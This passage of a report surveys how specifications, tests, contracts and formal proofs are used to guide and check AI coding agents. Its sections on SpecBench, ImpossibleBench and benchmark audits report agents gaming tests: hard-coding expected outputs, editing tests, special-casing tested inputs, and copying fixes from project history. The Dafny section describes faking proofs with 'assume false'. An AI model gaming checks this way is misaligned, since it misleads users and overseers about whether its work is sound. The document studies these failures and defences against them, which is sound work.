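Advocates have answers to both points, though they don't address her directly. Piskala recommends adding detail only where a reader could interpret a requirement in more than one way. He also wants agents to work in small steps, with a person reviewing each phase and tests checking the code against the specification. These checks would catch some departures from the specification, but not a misreading that the agent has repeated in the tests, which many teams also have agents write.

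Orint and Hirning (2026) defend the method on different grounds in *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, an account of its use in Microsoft's IT organization. Faster individual programmers hadn't made their teams faster, and Orint and Hirning argue that a shared specification lets people settle ambiguities before coding starts. In their view, time spent reading the specification replaces later meetings and rework. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this, but only in the few organizations where specifications passed between developers and people in other roles.

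There is little evidence that the method improves the software. Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that the method typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and that they couldn't prove it had improved the code. Piskala cites studies in which specifications cut errors by up to 50%, close to the 47.2% that Onagh and Nayebi measured with their long template. But people had written or refined those specifications, so the results may not hold for a file that an agent drafted and nobody read.

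If people will read only part of a specification, the acceptance criteria are a good choice. Of the eleven interviewees who themselves set or checked these criteria or the tests, two described verifying the agent's work as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The groups are small and may differ in other ways. A list of criteria is also much shorter than a full set of planning files, and a person can check each criterion against the finished program.

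## Tests as the specification

An agent may change a program dozens of times in an hour, so checking every acceptance criterion by hand after each edit is impractical. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program and compares its result with an expected one, so the agent can repeat the check after every edit. Tests can also settle questions that prose leaves open, if someone picks inputs for which the possible answers would produce different results.

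### Example tests and property-based tests

An example test gives one input and the result the program must return. Someone who wants drop-repeats could write:

```python
def test_example():
    assert remove_duplicates([2, 3, 1, 3]) == [2, 1]
```

The choice of input matters a great deal:

| Reading | Result for [1,2,3,2,4] | Result for [2,3,1,3] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-first | [1,2,3,4] | [2,3,1] |
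| Keep-last | [1,3,2,4] | [2,1,3] |
| Sorted-set | [1,2,3,4] | [1,2,3] |
| Drop-repeats | [1,3,4] | [2,1] |

A test based on the first list can't distinguish keep-first from sorted-set, because the list's distinct numbers already appear in ascending order. The second list is shorter but separates all four readings, because its numbers are out of order and the 1 falls between the two 3s. A good way to find such an input is to imagine a plausible wrong program and look for a list it would get wrong.

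A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. QuickCheck introduced this approach to Haskell programmers in 2000, and Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. One rule that fits drop-repeats is that reversing the list beforehand should have the same effect as reversing the result:

```python
@given(lists(integers(0, 5)))
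def test_reversal(numbers):
    backwards = numbers[::-1]
    assert remove_duplicates(backwards) == remove_duplicates(numbers)[::-1]
```

The list [1,2,1] is enough to catch the other three readings. It reads the same forwards and backwards, so the result must too. Drop-repeats passes because it returns [2]. Keep-first and sorted-set return [1,2] and keep-last returns [2,1], so all three fail.

The writer of this test didn't have to work out any expected results. But the rule is too weak on its own, since a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it. A second rule that no number may occur twice in the result would rule out that function, but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy both rules. Adding the example test rules out that function too. The range of inputs also matters. If the tool drew ten numbers at a time from a range of a million, the lists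 would almost never contain duplicates, and keep-first would pass.

Passing an example test shows that the program handles that one input correctly, while passing a property-based test shows only that the tool found no counterexample among the inputs it tried. A program could pass any finite set of examples by storing the expected answers and returning nonsense for every other input. Few human programmers would write such a program, so passing the tests is usually good evidence that their code works, but it is weaker evidence when an agent keeps editing the code until the tests pass.

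### TiCoder's yes-or-no questions

Many people find it hard to think of inputs that expose a misreading. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, finds them automatically and leaves the user to judge the results. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the steps:

1. The user describes a function in prose.
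2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It selects the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the test matches what the user wants. The user can answer yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function doesn't need to handle that input.
5. After a yes or no, it removes the candidates that contradict the answer. It can then ask about another test.
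6. It returns the remaining programs, with those that pass the most generated tests at the top, along with the tests the user approved.

If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*). The score is 1 if the candidates split evenly and 0 if they all pass or all fail.

Suppose the model writes one program for each reading of the duplicates request. The test that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,2,3,4] scores 1, because two programs pass and two fail. The test that [2,3,1,3] must give [2,3,1] scores 1/3, because one passes and three fail. TiCoder therefore asks about the first test, and a user who wants drop-repeats answers no. That leaves keep-last and drop-repeats. Asking whether [2,3,1,3] should give [2,1] decides between them. But this method can't detect an ambiguity if all the candidates share one reading, and neither can Monperrus's comparison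 of two programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students and the rest Microsoft staff. In each task, participants had to pick the one correct program out of five; the other four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Everyone did one task without TiCoder, one with yes-or-no questions, and one in which they typed the expected results.

| | Without TiCoder | Yes-or-no questions | Typed results |
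|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements. The researchers also chose tests that would expose one or two of the buggy programs, so a correct answer always shortened the list. In ordinary use, a model may suggest tests that don't expose any buggy programs.

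Typing the expected result gives TiCoder more information than answering yes or no, but it also gives people more chances to make a mistake. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who typed a result entered 3. The researchers caution that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

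If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct program from the list, so the researchers want users to be able to skip questions. In a larger trial, they used a reference solution to answer the questions without error. Across four models and two sets of exercises, asking five questions raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points on average, though real users would probably gain less.

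### The gap between visible and hidden tests

TiCoder uses tests to choose between programs that already exist. A coding agent can also read the tests and revise its program until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the resulting programs do on tests the agent hasn't seen. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000).

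Agents received a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined features that the specification already required to work together. In the database task, for example, visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test could do both in one query. The researchers measured the gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

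Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between the two.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Weaker models also had larger gaps, although their visible scores were almost the same as stronger models' scores. Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably reduce the gap and sometimes increased it.

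The most extreme case was a C compiler that stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs instead of compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software around the agent discarded the real compiler because it selected the version with the higher visible score.

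Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means achieving a high score without doing the intended task. The fake compiler fits that description, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns from joined tables. Combining features is harder than building them, so some gap would be likely even if every agent worked honestly. The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

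Showing the agent some tests that combine features reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9. But richer visible tests widened the gap by 25 points for the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. Better tests can reveal what is missing, but the agent still has to be able to build it.

### What human-written tests miss

There is little direct evidence on how much agents benefit from tests that people wrote. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides some from SWE-bench, which uses tests written by the projects' developers. Agents solved fewer of the original issues when they couldn't see these tests. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate from 80% to 83%.

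Zhao and colleagues examined a much larger example, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had used an established suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones.

Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The original suite contained only valid programs, so the agent never saw a test fail because the compiler accepted an invalid one. The score of 83.3% may overstate how well the compiler works, because 150 of the hidden tests came from the suite the developers had already used. A person writing tests for the duplicates function could leave a similar gap by testing only lists of numbers, when the program should report an error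 if a list contains text.

Benchmark tests can be too strict or too lenient relative to the prose they accompany. In one exercise from a popular Python set, the prose describes a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that a program that accepts "aa_bb_cc" fits this description, but the hidden tests reject it because their author wanted exactly two sequences.

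Other tests are too weak. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, in which agents could exploit the tests on 16% of the tasks using the task description alone. The same project had one agent tighten the tests while another confirmed that correct solutions still passed. That check is important because closing a loophole can easily make a test too strong.

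### When tests contradict the prose

If the tests are wrong, an agent can't both follow the prose and pass them. Zhong and colleagues created this conflict by altering tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a check that contradicted an existing one. The main instructions were to follow the prose, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed the altered tests had therefore broken its instructions.

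GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed result. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

The instructions and the agent's options had a large effect. These are GPT-5's results on tasks with contradictory checks:

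| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

"Pass all tests" is therefore a risky instruction when some tests may be wrong. Giving the models a formal way to stop also reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

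The exact rates are uncertain because some of the altered test files didn't work, including some that didn't compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had to exclude 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 66 of those with contradictory checks.

Newer models don't show steady improvement. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% of impossible coding problems, or 37.5% when instructed not to. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have been worse. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives it a rate of 81% on altered SWE-bench tasks, but doesn't describe how the rate was measured. According to R&D World, the testing organisation METR detected so much cheating by Sol that it couldn't produce a figure for the model's capability.

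Luo and colleagues found a sharp rise and then a sharp fall on ordinary, unaltered tasks. They used language models to audit successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of issues, and counted the tasks on which an agent had knowingly passed by illegitimate means:

| Anthropic model | Share of passed tasks | OpenAI model | Share of passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
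| Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The agents didn't all have the same access to the internet and project history, which may explain some of the differences between models. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but this explains little of the drop, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both passed.

In many of these cases, the agent found an existing solution in the project's history. The figures show that a passing test isn't evidence of how the agent arrived at its answer. A patch taken from the history may well be correct, so the figures don't measure how often users received faulty code.

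### Proving a conflict before work starts

SpecGuard looks for contradictions before an agent can exploit them. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. One agent reads the prose and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a small Lean program that models the intended behaviour. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the modelled behaviour fails a test.

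One task required Django, a Python framework for websites, to display years with four digits. Biyani and Dvijotham altered a test so that it expected year 1 to appear as "001" instead of "0001". SpecGuard derived a rule from the task's prose that adds zeros until there are four digits. Lean calculated that this rule gives "0001", which proved that no program could both follow the rule and pass the test.

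SpecGuard was compared with a simpler method in which a model inspected the task and gave its opinion five times, and the majority opinion was used. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks. False alarms were measured separately, on the original versions of the tasks.

| Result | SpecGuard | Model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Also proved it in Lean | 51.1% | – |
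| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly reported no conflict far less often than the simpler method, because it often reached no conclusion. With this model, it found slightly fewer conflicts than the simpler method. If a team held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the reported conflicts, it would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but also delay about 24% of the sound ones. Fable 5 found more of the conflicts, 72.8%, and proved 49.6%.

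A proof is reliable only if the translation into Lean is faithful. An expert examined 60 proofs and judged 52 of the translations faithful. In one of the others, the Lean code never compared the result with the test's expected value, so the proof would have succeeded whatever that value was. All 30 translations by Fable 5 and Opus 5 were faithful, compared with 12 of Sol's 15.

SpecGuard did better when it could also see the original test: Sol's share of proved conflicts rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. If somebody has edited an existing test, version control usually has the original, so a team could often supply both versions.

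Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real cases from GitHub in which a project's own tests conflicted with the intended behaviour. SpecGuard identified nine of the conflicts and gave proofs for eight of them. It wrongly reported no conflict in one case and was inconclusive on the other 12. A reported conflict is therefore a good reason to look at the test before starting work, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the test is correct.

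### Who should write the tests

Agents can write useful checks for their own work. In *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent divides a request into smaller requirements and traces which parts of the existing code each one involves. It then writes architecture checks, which confirm that the necessary parts exist and pass data to one another, and behaviour checks, which examine results, unusual inputs and changes in stored data. The agent runs these checks as it codes and uses any failures to guide its next edits.

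The researchers used FeatureBench, whose tasks add features to existing projects. These are the results on its full set of 200 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model throughout:

| Method | Hidden tests passed | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev, which writes a design in prose | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
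| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |

CodeSpec's lead is modest, and it didn't hold on every measure. On a smaller set of 100 tasks, it passed the most tests but fully solved 17, compared with 24 for Mini-SWE-Agent. Canedo cites a large advantage over textual specifications, but that result comes from part of a set of just 30 tasks. For requests under 3,000 words, executable and textual specifications gave similar results.

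In that set of 30, CodeSpec passed 70.7% of the tests, compared with 64.0% without behaviour checks and 66.6% without architecture checks. Each figure has a standard deviation of five to six points, so these results don't show which kind of check helps more.

CodeSpec's checks help an agent carry out its own plan, but like any tests an agent writes for itself, they can repeat its misreading of the request. FeatureBench requests average 4,800 words, which leaves relatively little room for misreading. When a request has more than one plausible reading, a person needs to supply or approve the expected results. The TiCoder study suggests that approving a proposed result is easier than producing one, so the agent can still do most of the writing.

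The person should also hide a few tests from the agent. SpecBench suggests that these should combine features, and the C compiler shows why some should use inputs that the program must reject. If the agent sees a hidden test's expected result while fixing a failure, that test is no longer hidden, and the person needs to replace it.

### Whether the agent may edit them

An agent needs to add tests as it builds new features, but it shouldn't be able to change the expected results that a person has approved. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents did about as well on the original tasks as they had with full access. Read-only tests reduced gaming most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the altered tasks mainly by editing the tests, but they didn't stop agents from writing code that treated the tested cases specially. Hiding the tests prevented nearly all the gaming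 but also lowered success on the original tasks.

The approved tests can go in a folder that the agent can read but not change, and the agent can add its own tests elsewhere. The final check should use a fresh copy of the approved tests. The agent also needs a way to report a test that seems wrong, because otherwise it can only fail the test or find a way around it.

Approved tests sometimes have to change. If the shop owner decides to keep the first address instead of the last, a correct program will fail the old test. The agent can propose a new expected result, but the owner should review that line separately from the rest of the code, because changing it changes the specification.

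## Contracts and formal specifications

Tests check a program only on inputs that somebody writes or a tool generates. A contract attaches a rule to the code, so the program can also check the rule on real data. If the rule is in a formal specification, a verifier can try to prove that the code obeys it for every allowed input. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them, but coding agents have become much better at writing them.

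### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A contract can have three parts. For a function that adds a customer to the shop's mailing list, they could be:

| Part | When it must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before the call | The new record contains an email address |
| Postcondition | After the call | The new customer is on the list |
| Invariant | Before and after every call | No email address is on the list twice |

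The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. If another part of the program passes a record without an email address, the function may do anything without breaking its contract. Each added precondition therefore makes the function easier to write. A function for removing duplicates could return every list unchanged if its precondition required a list without duplicates. An agent that can't meet a postcondition might add a precondition like this, so people should review new preconditions carefully.

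Computer scientists write a contract as a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true and the program C runs and finishes, Q is true afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} means that adding 1 to a number that isn't negative gives at least 1. In this basic form, a program that never finishes satisfies every triple, so verifiers usually also require a proof that the program finishes.

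### An exact contract for the duplicates request

Lahiri's contract for drop-repeats has two conditions. In Python, they are:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The contract fixes which numbers belong in the result, but not their order or how often they appear, so for [1,2,3,2,4] it accepts [4,3,1] as well as [1,1,3,4]. Two more conditions repair it:

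```python
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
assert result == sorted(result, key=numbers.index)
```

The first forbids repeats in the result, and the second requires the numbers to be in their original order.

| Result for [1,2,3,2,4] | Lahiri's contract | With no repeats | With no repeats and original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4,3,1] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
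| [1,1,3,4] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1,2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Someone who doesn't care about the order can leave out the last condition. Someone who wants all four can replace them with one line:

```python
assert result == [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

But this is almost the program itself, which could be:

```python
return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
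```

Comparing these two lines reveals little, because they would probably share any misreading. The contract is more useful if the real program works differently. The short version scans the whole list again for every number, so an agent might write a longer, faster program, and the contract could check that its results match the short version's.

A function that empties the original list and returns an empty list would satisfy even the exact line, because the assertion compares the result with the list as it is after the call. To rule this out, the contract needs a copy of the list from before the call, so that it can compare the result with that copy and check that the original hasn't changed.

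A specification adds more when a result is easier to describe than to compute. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The postcondition requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. A program that works digit by digit has to carry between columns, but the specification doesn't need to mention carrying.

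### Checking a contract while the program runs

A run-time check covers only the current execution. If an agent writes keep-first for someone who wanted drop-repeats, Lahiri's contract raises an error the first time a list contains duplicates, which may be a minute or a year after release. The program then stops before it uses the wrong list, which is usually better than sending a newsletter to the wrong people.

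The checks also take time. On a list of a million different numbers, the first line of Lahiri's contract makes a trillion comparisons. A team might therefore run a slow check only during testing, in which case it won't catch errors when the finished program runs.

Language models can write useful postconditions from prose. Endres and colleagues tested this on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, the models' postconditions caught one in eight bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs. Daikon can only describe what the program already does, whereas a model that reads the prose description can write a rule that the program breaks.

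That 2024 study used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote considerably better postconditions than the weaker models, so current models may well catch more than one bug in eight.

An invariant can cover more code than a postcondition. A class invariant is a rule that a class's data must satisfy after each of the class's functions has run. For example, a class that stores a sorted list could have the invariant that its numbers are in ascending order. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of separate function specifications, which leaves people with much less to review. He reports that ClassInvGen, a system that writes class invariants for C++ code, did better than both Daikon and asking a model for them directly.

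### From a request to an accepted proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate a proof with a short function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Suppose the request is "add up the whole numbers from 0 to n". A slightly adapted version of their specification is:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
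```

`requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The formula is a standard one. For n = 4, it gives 10, the same as 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. An agent might then write this loop:

```dafny
{
  var i := 0;
  total := 0;
  while i < n
  {
    i := i + 1;
    total := total + i;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it. The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny doesn't follow it step by step. Instead, it relies on loop invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every pass through the loop. The agent adds one below the `while` line:

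```dafny
    invariant total == i * (i + 1) / 2
```

Dafny still can't prove the postcondition. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n, but nothing in the invariant rules out that i has become greater than n. The agent adds a second invariant:

```dafny
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
```

Dafny can now complete the proof in four steps:

1. The invariants hold at the start. Both i and the total are 0, which fits the formula, and the precondition guarantees that n is at least 0.
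2. Each pass preserves them. If the total was i(i + 1)/2, adding i + 1 makes it (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the formula for the new value of i. The loop runs only while i is less than n, so the new value is at most n.
3. The postcondition holds at the end. By then i is at most n and not less than n, so it equals n, and the first invariant becomes the postcondition.
4. The loop finishes, because n − i falls by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when it reaches 0.

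The second and third steps follow Hoare's general rule for loops. If I stands for the invariants, B for the loop's condition and C for its body, the rule is:

If {I ∧ B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A rejection therefore doesn't always mean the code has a bug. The specification may be impossible to meet, or the proof may need another hint. Writing these hints by hand is a large part of why verification took so much work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

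Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, automates the cycle of writing, checking and repairing. An agent gets up to 20 attempts and receives Dafny's error messages after each failure. To prevent cheating, the software around the agent rejects any file that deletes part of the original specification or uses `assume`, which tells Dafny to accept a statement without proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so an agent could otherwise "prove" any program correct by writing `assume false`. A second model looks for subtler cheating, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true.

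### How often agents succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. In September 2025, they published results for nine models on more than 6,800 tasks. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
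| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so a team using one model should have expected lower success rates. The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Of the HumanEval exercises, 93.2% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, compared with 26.1% in Verus and 8.1% in Lean, although the Lean specifications came from a separate project.

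Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to spell out more of the steps. Verus extends Rust, a language for fast, low-level programs, and the model has to handle details such as numbers that grow too large for the computer to store, which isn't a problem in Dafny because its whole numbers have no such limit.

Adding a prose description to the formal specification didn't help. On a set of 157 exercises, the share that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. Prose might still help expose mistakes in the specification, but the benchmark didn't measure this because it only checked whether a program met its formal specification. About a quarter of the solved tasks that the researchers inspected had weak or badly translated specifications.

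Results have improved since then, most clearly on DafnyBench, which removes the hints from 782 finished programs and tests whether a model can restore them. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.1. AxDafny reached 92.7% in 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, DafnyBench tests local proof repairs rather than work on whole projects.

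Breen and colleagues therefore also tested AxDafny on 250 competition problems that required it to write both the program and the proof. With GPT-5.5, a single attempt succeeded on 11.6% of them. AxDafny, with its 20 attempts, solved 56.4% overall, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

They then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 of the 127 programs passed. Of the others, 83 were too slow and six used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. This was partly because Dafny's versions of some data structures run slowly in Python. The specifications also had no limits on time or memory, so an agent could choose a slow method that was easy to prove correct. If speed matters, the program still needs a speed test.

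Agents can also verify larger pieces of software. Lahiri describes VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 Verus data structure modules, including hash maps and B-trees. The Lean benchmark *Vero* (2026) contains 43 multi-module projects. The best system fully solved 27 of them when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Ten of the projects were not solved by any system.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

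In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about two person-years to write and 20 to verify.

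The project didn't ask anyone to write a specification. It used the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
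2. Other software generates a formal statement that this program never crashes, using exact models of the processor and of Linux.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process repeats with the new version.

A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read it because Rocq checks every step. People still have to trust Rocq, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the statement that Claude proved.

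Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests end normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Some fuzz tests check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing it with the original, so their proofs also cover correct behaviour. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. When a proof required patching the library, the proof applies to the patched version, not the one people already had.

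The main limitation is that a fuzz test uses the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues constructed an example with a library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. The fuzz test reads once, but the library has a bug that shows up only on a second read. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. A proof that the fuzz test never crashes would be correct, but any program that read the stream in two parts could still trigger the bug.

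They propose replacing the fuzz test with one that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls, such as open, read, read, close. The preconditions determine which sequences are legal. For example, a program may read only from an open stream. Lim and colleagues have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges, without proofs. The proofs are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length.

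The proofs also leave out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at runtime, and faulty hardware, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. They apply to RISC-V programs, while most desktop computers and servers use other processors. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) has since described a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, a far more common type of processor.

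Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years therefore exaggerates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, a much stronger property than never crashing. But agents have begun to prove deeper properties too. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that this proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

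An independent test of another project suggests that such proofs prevent the errors they cover. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of zlib with proofs in Lean, and kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break it. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to the account quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

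In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to replace the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the properties proved. For one of the 123 libraries, an accurate label might be "this fuzz test never crashes on inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V computer". This label is long, but a user can see from it that reading twice from a stream may still be unsafe.

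### When the specification becomes the program

With a domain-specific language, a tool generates the program from the specification. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which produces parsers for network messages. A parser reads incoming bytes, checks that they form a valid message and splits them into fields. Attackers can send it any bytes they like, so a memory error in a parser is especially dangerous. A public standard defines each format, mostly in prose. It might describe a length field as the size of the whole message, including an eight-byte header, so any value below 8 is invalid.

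In 3DGen, several agents first translate the prose into 3D, a language for describing the fields of a message and the values each can take. A tool generates test messages from the draft, and the agents use the results to correct it. The EverParse compiler then turns the finished description into C or Rust code, with a guarantee that the parser matches the description and makes no memory errors. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including ones used in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

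This approach avoids the problem Böckeler had when she regenerated code from a prose specification and got varying results, because EverParse follows fixed rules and isn't a language model. A misreading is still possible in the first stage. If the agents interpret the length field as excluding the header when it doesn't, EverParse will generate a parser that accepts the wrong messages.

The method also works only for problems where somebody has built a suitable language. A 3D description can specify which messages are valid, but not what the program should do with them. The shop owner's rule that a current address matters more than an old one would need a different language, and building one for a single mailing list would take far more work than writing the program.

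### What resists formal statement

Some requirements have an exact meaning but are difficult to write down. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events at unpredictable times, or for a machine learning pipeline. Researchers have notations for the order of events, and Lim and colleagues use one to state rules such as "open before reading". But proofs about concurrent programs are still difficult, and *Vero* has no such projects because their specifications were hard to translate into Lean.

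Appearance and usability are a different kind of problem. Keles compares software to a car, where a database is like the engine, which has a clearly defined job, and the user interface is like the seat. Designers can follow guidelines for a seat or an interface, but the result also depends on taste and on what users want, and no formula determines when it is right.

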